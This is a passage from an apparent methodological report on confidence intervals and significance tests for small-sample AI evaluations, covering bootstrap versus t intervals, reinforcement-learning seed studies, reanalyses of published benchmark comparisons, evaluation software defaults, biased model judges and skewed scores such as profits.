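The real-data figures are therefore a fair guide for question-answering benchmarks of ordinary difficulty. They overstate coverage for a system that passes 95% of its items. At that pass rate, the t interval's coverage with 15 episodes is 0.54, whatever the source of the scores. Neither collection includes long agent tasks, on which many attempts may score exactly 0.

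At n = 100, every partial-credit method in the table has coverage above 95%, even the percentile bootstrap, whose intervals are slightly too narrow in theory. Drawing without replacement would explain this. By the formula above, a perfect 95% interval would have 96.6% coverage if the 100 scores came from a set of about 700. With 15 scores from such a set, the effect is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the shortfalls at n = 15 are real.

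### Recorded differences between two models

For paired pass/fail scores, the bootstrap again did better on the recorded results than on the invented ones. With 15 items, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 0.830, compared with 0.629 on the invented results. The Bonett–Price interval's coverage on the recorded results was 0.982, so it is still wider than necessary.

Paired partial-credit scores are the exception. With 15 items, coverage was 0.906 for the percentile bootstrap, 0.937 for the t interval and 0.945 for the logit-t interval. The first two are about one percentage point lower than on invented scores. This may be because the invented pairs had distributions of the same shape, so most of the skewness cancelled in the difference. Real models can differ in the shape of their score distributions as well as in their average.

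To measure false positives, Arawjo needed pairs of systems with no true difference, which are rare among real models. Arawjo therefore took two models' scores and, for each item, chose at random whether to swap them. With 20 partial-credit items, the paired t test then gave false positives 5.1% of the time and the bootstrap test 7.0%, almost the same rates as on invented scores. This shows that the bootstrap interval is too narrow, but because random swapping removes any skewness from the differences, it doesn't show how well either method works when they are skewed.

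### One algorithm compared with itself

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, faced the problem of small samples years earlier. Training the same algorithm twice from different random seeds (the starting values for its random choices) can produce one good system and one poor one. Each complete training run therefore counts as one observation, and the goal is to estimate the algorithm's average score over new runs. Since a run can take days, many papers report five or fewer.

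*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with identical settings except for the random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, a t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although both came from the same algorithm.

One striking split doesn't reveal how often this happens. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and even a perfect test at the 5% level would find a significant difference in about six of them. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, turned the demonstration into a measurement. They took 42 recorded runs of DDPG, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, and repeated these steps many times for each group size n from 2 to 21:

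1. Draw 2n of the 42 runs at random.
2. Split them into two groups of n, as if they came from two algorithms.
3. Test for a difference between the groups. Any significant result is a false positive.

This design has an advantage over comparing a sample with the average of the whole record. Drawing without replacement brings each group's average closer to the overall average, but it also makes the two groups differ slightly more, because a high score drawn into one group is not available to the other. These effects cancel exactly in the variance of the difference between the two averages.

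The researchers compared a percentile bootstrap with *Welch's t-test*. Runs of two algorithms have no natural pairing, so Welch's interval uses the standard deviation of each group:

difference ± t × √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

The degrees of freedom come from a formula that allows for unequal standard deviations. With two groups of five, they lie between 4 and 8.

With five runs per group, the bootstrap test had a false-positive rate of about 10%, and Welch's test had a rate slightly above 5%. The bootstrap's rate is close to the 12% expected for normal scores, where its interval excludes 0 whenever the absolute value of the t statistic exceeds about 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n), with n the number of runs per group. The recorded scores seemed to form two clumps instead of a bell curve, but the narrowness of the bootstrap interval raised the false-positive rate by about as much.

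In a comparison of two versions of DDPG with five runs each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's 95% interval for the difference, about [−360, 3,130], includes 0, but the bootstrap percentile interval, about [80, 2,690], does not. (The paper gives the percentile interval's lower end as 795, which is too high for these standard deviations, but the interval excludes 0 either way.) With ten runs each, the difference was significant by both methods. The bootstrap result from five runs was therefore probably right, but its interval was about 25% too short.

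### Twenty runs or fifty?

Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and a year later they raised that minimum to 50. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) used 192 recorded runs of each of two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on Half-Cheetah. They shifted both sets of scores to the same average, so that any significant difference between samples drawn from the two sets was a false positive. They did the same with simulated scores from normal, two-peaked and strongly skewed distributions.

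The bootstrap had too many false positives in small samples, whatever the distribution of scores. For normal scores, its theoretical false-positive rate is 8% with ten runs per algorithm, 6.4% with 20 and 5.5% with 50. Because the error falls gradually, the choice between a minimum of 20 runs and a minimum of 50 depends on how much excess error a researcher will accept. Welch's test needs no such minimum for normal scores.

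Splitting one algorithm's runs into two groups of equal size can hide errors caused by skewness, because both groups come from the same distribution and their skewness cancels in the difference. The 2019 study also compared normal scores with skewed scores that varied twice as much. In that comparison, the false-positive rate was about 10% for Welch's test too, even in large samples. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 1% instead of 5%, when the distributions are in doubt. This is sensible if a false claim would have serious consequences, but it also makes real improvements harder to detect.

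Real improvements are hard to detect with few runs. When two algorithms had normally distributed scores and their averages differed by one standard deviation, Welch's test at the 5% level detected the difference only 27% of the time with five runs each, 55% with ten, and 86% with 20. The bootstrap test detected it 46% of the time with five runs, but only because that test reports differences too readily in general.

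### Pooling runs over many games

Twenty runs are practical on one simulated robot but not on a large suite of games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of computation on a graphics processor. They therefore looked for a method that works with three to ten runs per game, and chose to calculate one interval for the whole suite instead of one for each game.

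The *stratified bootstrap* resamples each game separately:

1. For each game, draw N runs with replacement from its N recorded runs.
2. Combine the scores from all games and calculate the average, or another summary.
3. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the results.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested bootstrap intervals using 200 training runs of an algorithm called DER on each of 26 Atari games. It drew 10,000 small sets of runs without replacement and counted how often the 95% interval from a set contained the value from all 200 runs. For single games, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs to approach 95% coverage, and coverage for many games was still below 95% with 30. For summaries of all 26 games, five to ten runs per game were enough, but intervals from three runs were too narrow.

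Pooling helps because errors in the different games' estimated standard deviations largely cancel. With five runs of one game, the estimate is often far too low, and the percentile bootstrap, unlike Student's t, has no larger multiplier to compensate. Over 26 games, some estimates are too low and others too high, so the estimated standard error of the overall average is much more accurate. The average over 26 games is also less skewed than the average for one game, by a factor of about five if all games vary about equally.

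One fault doesn't cancel. As in the welfare survey with two people per stratum, the standard error stays too small by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), however many games there are. The following coverages come from theory and assume normal scores that vary equally in every game:

| Runs per game | One game | Average over many games | Average over many games, drawn from 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% | 89% |
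| 5 | 85% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| 30 | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| 50 | 94% | 95% | 97% |

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern, including coverage above 95% with 50 or more runs. They attribute this excess to error in the "true" value, which they estimated from a finite number of runs. The last column shows that drawing without replacement from 200 runs is enough to produce the excess.

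For a plain average over games, an evaluator can correct the remaining fault by skipping the resampling and using the calculation for new runs of fixed items, treating each game as an item. Like the stratified bootstrap, this calculation doesn't include uncertainty about how the algorithm would do on other games.

### The interquartile mean

Pooling works less well when a few games dominate the average. Atari researchers usually rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. On this scale, two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond. An average that includes such a score depends mostly on that game, so its confidence interval is hardly better than one from a single game. The median over games avoids this problem but wastes data. In tests with artificially raised scores, detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement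 took about 100.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* as a compromise. It is the average of all run scores after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. In their tests, it had much shorter intervals than the median and needed fewer runs to detect the same improvement. Its standard error across many games has no simple formula, so the bootstrap is useful.

But the interquartile mean estimates a different quantity from the average. The ten scores in the running example have an average of 0.29 and an interquartile mean of about 0.16, because the interquartile mean leaves out the two best attempts. If those attempts had both scored 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 1.0, it would be the same. An evaluator who wants to know how much the system achieves on average therefore needs an interval for the average, even if the interval for the interquartile mean is shorter.

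Patterson and colleagues make the same objection about failures. In nearly every environment they tested, a few DQN runs failed catastrophically. On a spacecraft-landing task, for example, some of the trained systems flew away. The interquartile mean of the runs on one task discards these failures, although a user of the algorithm would want to know about them. They consider the interquartile mean more suitable for collections of tasks in which some are trivial and others nearly impossible, which is also the use its proponents intended.

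### Failures that a small sample misses

Neither the t interval nor the bootstrap can account for failures that don't occur in the sample. Patterson and colleagues illustrate this with DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task on which about 5% of runs do very badly. They computed several intervals from ten runs that all happened to go well, and compared them with the average of 250 runs. The t interval and the percentile bootstrap interval both lay entirely above that average. Only an empirical Bernstein interval contained it, and that interval covered most of the possible range.

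At this failure rate, a sample of 10 runs has a 60% chance of containing no failures. The researchers found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example. That looks optimistic as a general rule, because 36% of 20-run samples would contain no failures. Getting that probability below 5% takes 59 runs.

They nevertheless recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, and the t interval only when the scores look roughly normal. They prefer the bootstrap because it makes fewer assumptions, although it needs more data to give tight intervals. With few runs, however, the percentile bootstrap interval is shorter than the t interval, and the recorded runs of DDPG show that it is too short. Their PuddleWorld example doesn't favour the bootstrap either, because both methods failed. Looking at the scores first is good practice, but if all ten runs succeeded,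 a plot of them cannot show that the agent sometimes fails.

The methods from 2021 have since spread beyond games. For example, *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals. The number of runs is still a problem when developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives a standard deviation between runs of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, a developer would need 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points at the 5% level, 44 runs for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures use multipliers from the normal distribution, and the t-test raises the first from 16 to 17. With ten runs of each version, the smallest gain that a t-test would detect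 80% of the time is about 6.6 points.

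## Published comparisons and how their intervals were computed

Published papers more often leave out the interval than use a poorly chosen one. If a paper gives its scores and the number of questions, a reader can often work out how many questions were passed and calculate a better interval. Doing so changes some published conclusions, while others hold under every method.

### How many papers report uncertainty

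The 16% figure comes from *Measuring what Matters*, a survey by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

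The survey found that 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is a narrower finding than the summary that 16% report any statistics. The survey did not assess whether those estimates suited the data.

The exact figure is also uncertain. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the survey's questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But even if the reviewers missed half of the papers that used statistics, two thirds of the papers surveyed would still have used none. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, so practice may have improved since.

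The t interval and the bootstrap both treat a benchmark's items as a random draw from a larger population. The survey also found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling to choose their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators, which use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's average on such questions poorly predicts how it handles larger numbers, and changing the interval's multiplier can't correct for that.

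### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. It is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith (2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond what a benchmark covers.

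With only a few episodes, a standard error is a poor substitute for a confidence interval, because doubling it gives too narrow a range. Arawjo criticises official guidance for asking for intervals without recommending a method for small samples. This leaves evaluators to choose a method themselves, and many choose a bootstrap.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does even less to fill this gap. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to choose the number of items and trials by weighing statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) against cost. The guide does not cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, where small samples are most common.

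The most detailed official treatment is the work by Keller and colleagues that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Besides simple averages, they recommend *generalized linear mixed models*. A simple model of this kind for pass/fail scores is

log-odds of a pass = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

where the difficulties follow a distribution, usually a normal one, whose spread the model estimates from the data. The evaluator fits the model to the results of many systems at once and then calculates each system's average over the whole distribution of difficulties.

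For 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions, the statistical model gave shorter intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The extra precision depends on the statistical model's assumptions. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions with 22 systems and plenty of questions, but has almost no data for checking them with one system and ten items. Arawjo also notes that such models are hard to fit to small samples.

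Mixed models can also show whether more runs or more items would do more to reduce the uncertainty. The systems averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, scores varied more between items but less between runs. Repeating the runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the logic questions, while the table problems need new items.

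### What common software calculates

Many evaluators report whatever their software prints. Arawjo found that two industry tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, gave no measure of uncertainty, and that a third, LLM Comparator, displayed 95% intervals with no description of how it calculated them.

Three widely used packages do calculate uncertainty, but in different ways:

| Software | Usual output for an average score | Running example (ten scores) | 20 passes out of 20 |
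|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | standard error, s/√n | 0.117 | 0 |
| LM Evaluation Harness | standard error, s/√n | 0.117 | 0 |
| SciPy's bootstrap function | 95% BCa interval from 9,999 resamples | about [0.12, 0.58] | no interval, with a warning |

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, sensibly defaults to averaging repeated runs of each item before calculating the standard error, so it doesn't treat five runs of 30 items as 150 independent episodes. The LM Evaluation Harness prints its standard error after a ± sign, which readers can easily mistake for a 95% interval. The harness uses a bootstrap only for statistics without a simple formula, such as F1.

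SciPy, a general library for scientific computing, uses BCa by default for bootstrap intervals. The theory and the simulations suggest that this is a poor default for 10 or 20 episodes, because BCa intervals are too narrow. SciPy also offers the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals through its binomial test, and Bowyer and colleagues print a few lines of code for them. The printed code gives the method name before the confidence level, but SciPy takes them in the opposite order, so they need to be swapped.

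None of these defaults gives a t interval, but evaluators can get one by multiplying the standard error from either of the first two packages by the t multiplier.

### A bootstrap on 45 questions

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tested an inexpensive way to adapt a language model without retraining it. Their method adds a fixed number to the model's score for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), which makes some tokens more likely and others less so wherever they could appear. They compared it with the unchanged model, with a cruder version that shares 32 numbers among all the tokens, and with LoRA, a form of retraining that changes the model itself.

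One of their tests was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. They used 80% of the questions for training and 10% for choosing settings, which left 45 for the test. The published accuracies correspond to 10, 11, 13 and 14 correct answers. All intervals below are in percentage points:

| Version | Correct out of 45 | Published bootstrap interval | t interval | Wilson interval |
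|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 10 (22%) | [9, 36] | [10, 35] | [13, 36] |
| 32 shared numbers | 11 (24%) | [11, 38] | [11, 38] | [14, 39] |
| One number per token | 13 (29%) | [16, 42] | [15, 43] | [18, 43] |
| LoRA | 14 (31%) | [18, 44] | [17, 45] | [20, 46] |

The published margin is ±13.33 points in every row. Accuracy on 45 questions can change only in steps of one question, or 2.22 points, and 13.33 points is exactly six steps. The ± format also hides asymmetry. For the unchanged model, a percentile interval calculated from all possible resamples would be [11, 36], which extends further above the model's accuracy than below it.

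The choice of method hardly matters for these single scores. All 12 intervals contain 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so this test doesn't show that any version does better than chance.

Cohen and colleagues describe their method's gains as small but consistent, and name GPQA as one of the two benchmarks where the gain is clearest. On GPQA, their method answers three more questions correctly. Testing this gain properly requires the paired results, which the published totals don't include, although the totals do limit what the paired results could be.

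The most favourable case is that the adapted version answered all ten of the unchanged model's questions correctly and three more. It would then have won three disagreements and lost none. For LoRA, the most favourable case is four wins and no losses. Even then, the evidence is weak:

| Most favourable case | Paired t interval | Percentile bootstrap | Bonett–Price interval | McNemar mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
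| One number per token: 3 wins, 0 losses | [−1, 14] | [0, 16] | [−3, 16] | 0.125 |
| LoRA: 4 wins, 0 losses | [0.2, 18] | [2, 18] | [−1, 18] | 0.063 |

The three-question gain is therefore not significant under any method, whatever the overlap. For LoRA, the conclusion could depend on the method. In the most favourable case, the t and bootstrap intervals would exclude 0, but the Bonett–Price interval and McNemar's test, which are better suited to so few disagreements, would not support a claim that LoRA helps on these questions.

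The data don't rule out a real gain of 6.7 points, which would be worth having. If the two versions disagreed on 20% of questions, an evaluator would need about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

### A gain that survives every method

The other benchmark Cohen and colleagues single out is MATH, from which they used 5,000 mathematics problems. The unchanged model solved 30.30% of them and the adapted version 33.14%, a gain of 2.84 points. The published intervals, [29.0, 31.6] and [31.8, 34.4], don't overlap, so an interval for the difference must exclude 0.

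Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives [1.0, 4.7] for the gain. The paired interval depends on how many problems both versions solved. It would be widest if they solved none in common, with 1,657 problems solved only by the adapted version and 1,515 only by the unchanged one. The paired t, Bonett–Price and percentile bootstrap intervals would then all be about [0.6, 5.0].

The conclusion also holds after correcting for multiple comparisons. The paper makes nine comparisons, testing three adapted versions against the unchanged model on three benchmarks. A Šidák correction for all nine widens the interval computed without the pairing to [0.3, 5.4], which still excludes zero.

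The gain on GPQA was more than twice the gain on MATH, but only the MATH gain has good statistical support, because the MATH test had over 100 times as many questions. The choice between t and the bootstrap does not change this.

All these intervals apply to the same adapted model attempting new problems. Retraining on different examples could produce different numbers for the tokens and a different gain. Resampling the test problems cannot measure that variation, so a claim about the method in general would need several training runs.

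### Perfect scores on 20 questions

Bowyer and colleagues illustrate the problem of small tests using real results from a LangChain benchmark, which has 20 questions that test how well language models use software tools. They plot 95% normal intervals for several models' accuracy. Some intervals extend outside the range from 0 to 1, and others have zero width.

These faults reveal roughly what the scores were. The models with zero-width intervals answered all 20 questions correctly or all 20 incorrectly. The normal interval goes above 1 if the share of failures is positive but below

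1 / (1 + n/z²)

which is 16% for n = 20 and z = 1.96. One, two or three failures are enough. By the same calculation, one, two or three passes make the interval go below 0.

In a comparison, an interval of zero width is more misleading than one that extends above 1, because a reader will probably notice that the second is wrong. Suppose one model answers all 20 questions correctly and another answers 16. Their normal intervals are the single point 1 and [0.62, 0.98], which don't overlap, so the first model appears to be clearly better.

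A perfect score makes the comparison easy to check, because the totals determine the paired results. The perfect model wins every disagreement, and the number of disagreements is the number of questions the other model failed:

| Other model's score | Its normal interval | Bonett–Price interval for the difference | McNemar mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 out of 20 | [0.69, 1.01] | [−0.05, 0.33] | 0.125 |
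| 16 out of 20 | [0.62, 0.98] | [−0.02, 0.39] | 0.063 |
| 15 out of 20 | [0.56, 0.94] | [0.01, 0.44] | 0.031 |

For the model with 16 correct answers, the normal intervals suggest a real difference from the perfect score, but under the better methods the difference narrowly misses significance. With 15 correct answers, the difference is significant under both approaches. On a benchmark of this size, a perfect score is therefore significantly better than another score only if the gap is at least five questions, even before any correction for comparing several models.

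Parts of larger benchmarks have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a model solves both problems in a category of two, the Wilson interval for its score in that category is [0.34, 1]. Charts of results by category should therefore show these intervals or merge the smallest categories.

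They also argue that evaluators should treat every subtask separately, because scores from different subtasks don't have the same distribution. This is right for claims about a subtask but too strict for the overall average. The central limit theorem doesn't require every score to have the same distribution. If a benchmark has a fixed number of questions in each category, the ordinary standard error is usually slightly too large for the overall average, because it includes differences between categories that stay the same each time the test is repeated.

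### Rankings that the data cannot support

A bootstrap can also be sensible on a small test if the paper's conclusions allow for the width of the intervals. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared ways to predict whether an AI agent has succeeded at a task, using four sets of 50 to 200 tasks.

Their measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. The ordinary t interval does not apply because the AUROC compares pairs of tasks rather than averaging episode scores. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks is a reasonable choice.

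The bootstrap intervals were often wide. Among sets of results with at least 20 successes and 20 failures, the median half-width was 0.10. An AUROC of 0.70 with that half-width is clearly better than chance, but its interval also includes 0.65 and 0.75, which would rank the predictor well below or above its competitors. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore treat the rankings within each set of results as descriptive and base their conclusions on patterns that recur across models and on paired comparisons.

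This is a better response to a small sample than looking for a method with shorter intervals. The number of tasks is also a misleading guide to precision here. If an agent succeeds on only five of 114 tasks, every comparison between a success and a failure involves one of those five. The AUROC then depends heavily on them, and a bootstrap can only resample the same successes.

### When the scores themselves are biased

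The corrections so far change the width or position of an interval but leave the scores themselves unchanged. Many evaluations use a language model to judge the answers, and a judge biased towards one group can produce a significant difference where none exists.

Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained human raters gave the topics almost the same average score, between 3.06 and 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score from six language-model judges was 0.17 points lower for one topic than for another (p = 0.0003). On a sample of essays, the judges' scores agreed with human ratings at a level conventionally called "substantial".

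A t interval or a bootstrap on the judges' scores would have been precise about the wrong quantity, the average score that these judges would give to new essays. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of human ratings to correct this. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judges' average over all essays + average of (human − judge) over the essays that humans rated

The second term removes the judges' average bias. It also adds uncertainty, because it comes from a small sample:

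variance ≈ Var(judge) / (all essays) + Var(human − judge) / (essays with human ratings)

With 30 human ratings per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, randomly choosing which essays had human ratings each time. The corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of these runs, as expected when the topics hardly differ.

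Each topic had between 176 and 297 judged essays, but Arawjo estimates that the judges' scores and the 30 human ratings together gave about as much information as 47 human ratings per topic. Methods for small samples are therefore relevant even to a test with thousands of machine-marked answers, if people have checked only a few dozen.

### Tokens, money and other scores without an upper limit

With enough data, the ordinary methods work even for running times, costs and profits. Cohen and colleagues also trained their method to shorten answers, and measured the average length on 5,000 mathematics problems:

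| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction, ignoring pairing | Reduction, worst case for pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 941.0 | 864.2 | [65, 88] | [61, 93] |
| Gemma-9B | 315.8 | 299.3 | [9, 24] | [6, 27] |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018.1 | 1,017.6 | [−1.7, 2.7] | [−2.7, 3.7] |

*95% intervals calculated from the published margins. The worst case adds the two margins together.*

The conclusion that Llama's and Gemma's answers became shorter holds whatever the correlation between the paired lengths. For Qwen, even in the worst case, the interval rules out a reduction of more than about four tokens in 1,018, so the method had practically no effect on the average length of its answers. By Cochran's rule, 5,000 answers are enough for a skewness of up to 14.

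Evaluators with only a few episodes often log-transform or trim the scores to reduce the effect of extreme values. Both methods can give shorter or more reliable intervals, but like the interquartile mean, they estimate a different quantity from the mean score.

Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop five times and finishes with these profits:

$300, $600, $900, $1,700, $6,500

The average is $2,000. The *geometric mean*, found by averaging the logarithms of the profits and converting back, is $1,120. The *trimmed mean*, the average of the three profits left after dropping the highest and lowest, is $1,070.

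| Method | What it estimates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | average | $2,000 | [−$1,190, $5,190] |
| Percentile bootstrap | average | $2,000 | [$540, $4,300] |
| t on logarithms, converted back | geometric mean | $1,120 | [$260, $4,780] |
| t on trimmed scores | trimmed mean | $1,070 | [−$730, $2,870] |

*The trimmed interval has two degrees of freedom. Its standard error comes from the five scores after replacing the highest and lowest with their nearest neighbours.*

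The bootstrap interval for the average excludes losses and is much shorter than the t interval, but with five episodes it is too narrow even for normal scores, and these are far from normal. Their skewness is 1.35, close to the maximum of 1.5 for five scores, so the sample gives little idea of how skewed the population is.

The interval from logarithms has a different problem, because it doesn't apply to the average at all. If the profits follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normal, the average can be recovered with the formula

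average = geometric mean × e^(variance of the logarithms / 2)

For the five profits, this gives about $2,220. The variance of the logarithms is very uncertain with only five runs, and an approximate interval that allows for this extends from about $310 to $15,900. The logarithmic method therefore loses most of its apparent precision when it is used to estimate the average.

The choice of target can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second agent earns $1,500 in every run. The first agent has the higher average, but the second has the higher geometric mean and trimmed mean. An owner of 1,000 such shops who wants the largest total profit should choose by the average. An owner of a single shop may reasonably prefer the second agent, which earns more in a typical run. Arawjo focuses on averages partly because medians, a more extreme form of trimming, hide rare but important results.

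The same reversal can happen in training. To shorten answers, Cohen and colleagues rewarded the logarithm of a fixed maximum divided by the answer's length, so the average reward rises as the geometric mean length falls. Suppose one version of a model writes answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens and another writes answers of 20 and 1,200. The second earns a higher average reward because its geometric mean is 155 tokens instead of 316. But its average length is 610 tokens instead of 550, so a user who pays by the token would pay more for it. Cohen and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing their final settings by actual answer length.

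Logarithms also fail if a score can be zero or negative, as a profit can. Adding a constant to every score makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the constant.

A limit on the score is easier to interpret and avoids the problem that Bahadur and Savage identified, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. If the evaluator counts profits above $5,000 as $5,000, the first agent's average falls to $1,700, still ahead of the second agent's $1,500. With a limit of $3,000, it falls to $1,300 and the second agent is ahead, so an evaluator who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose which agent ranks first.
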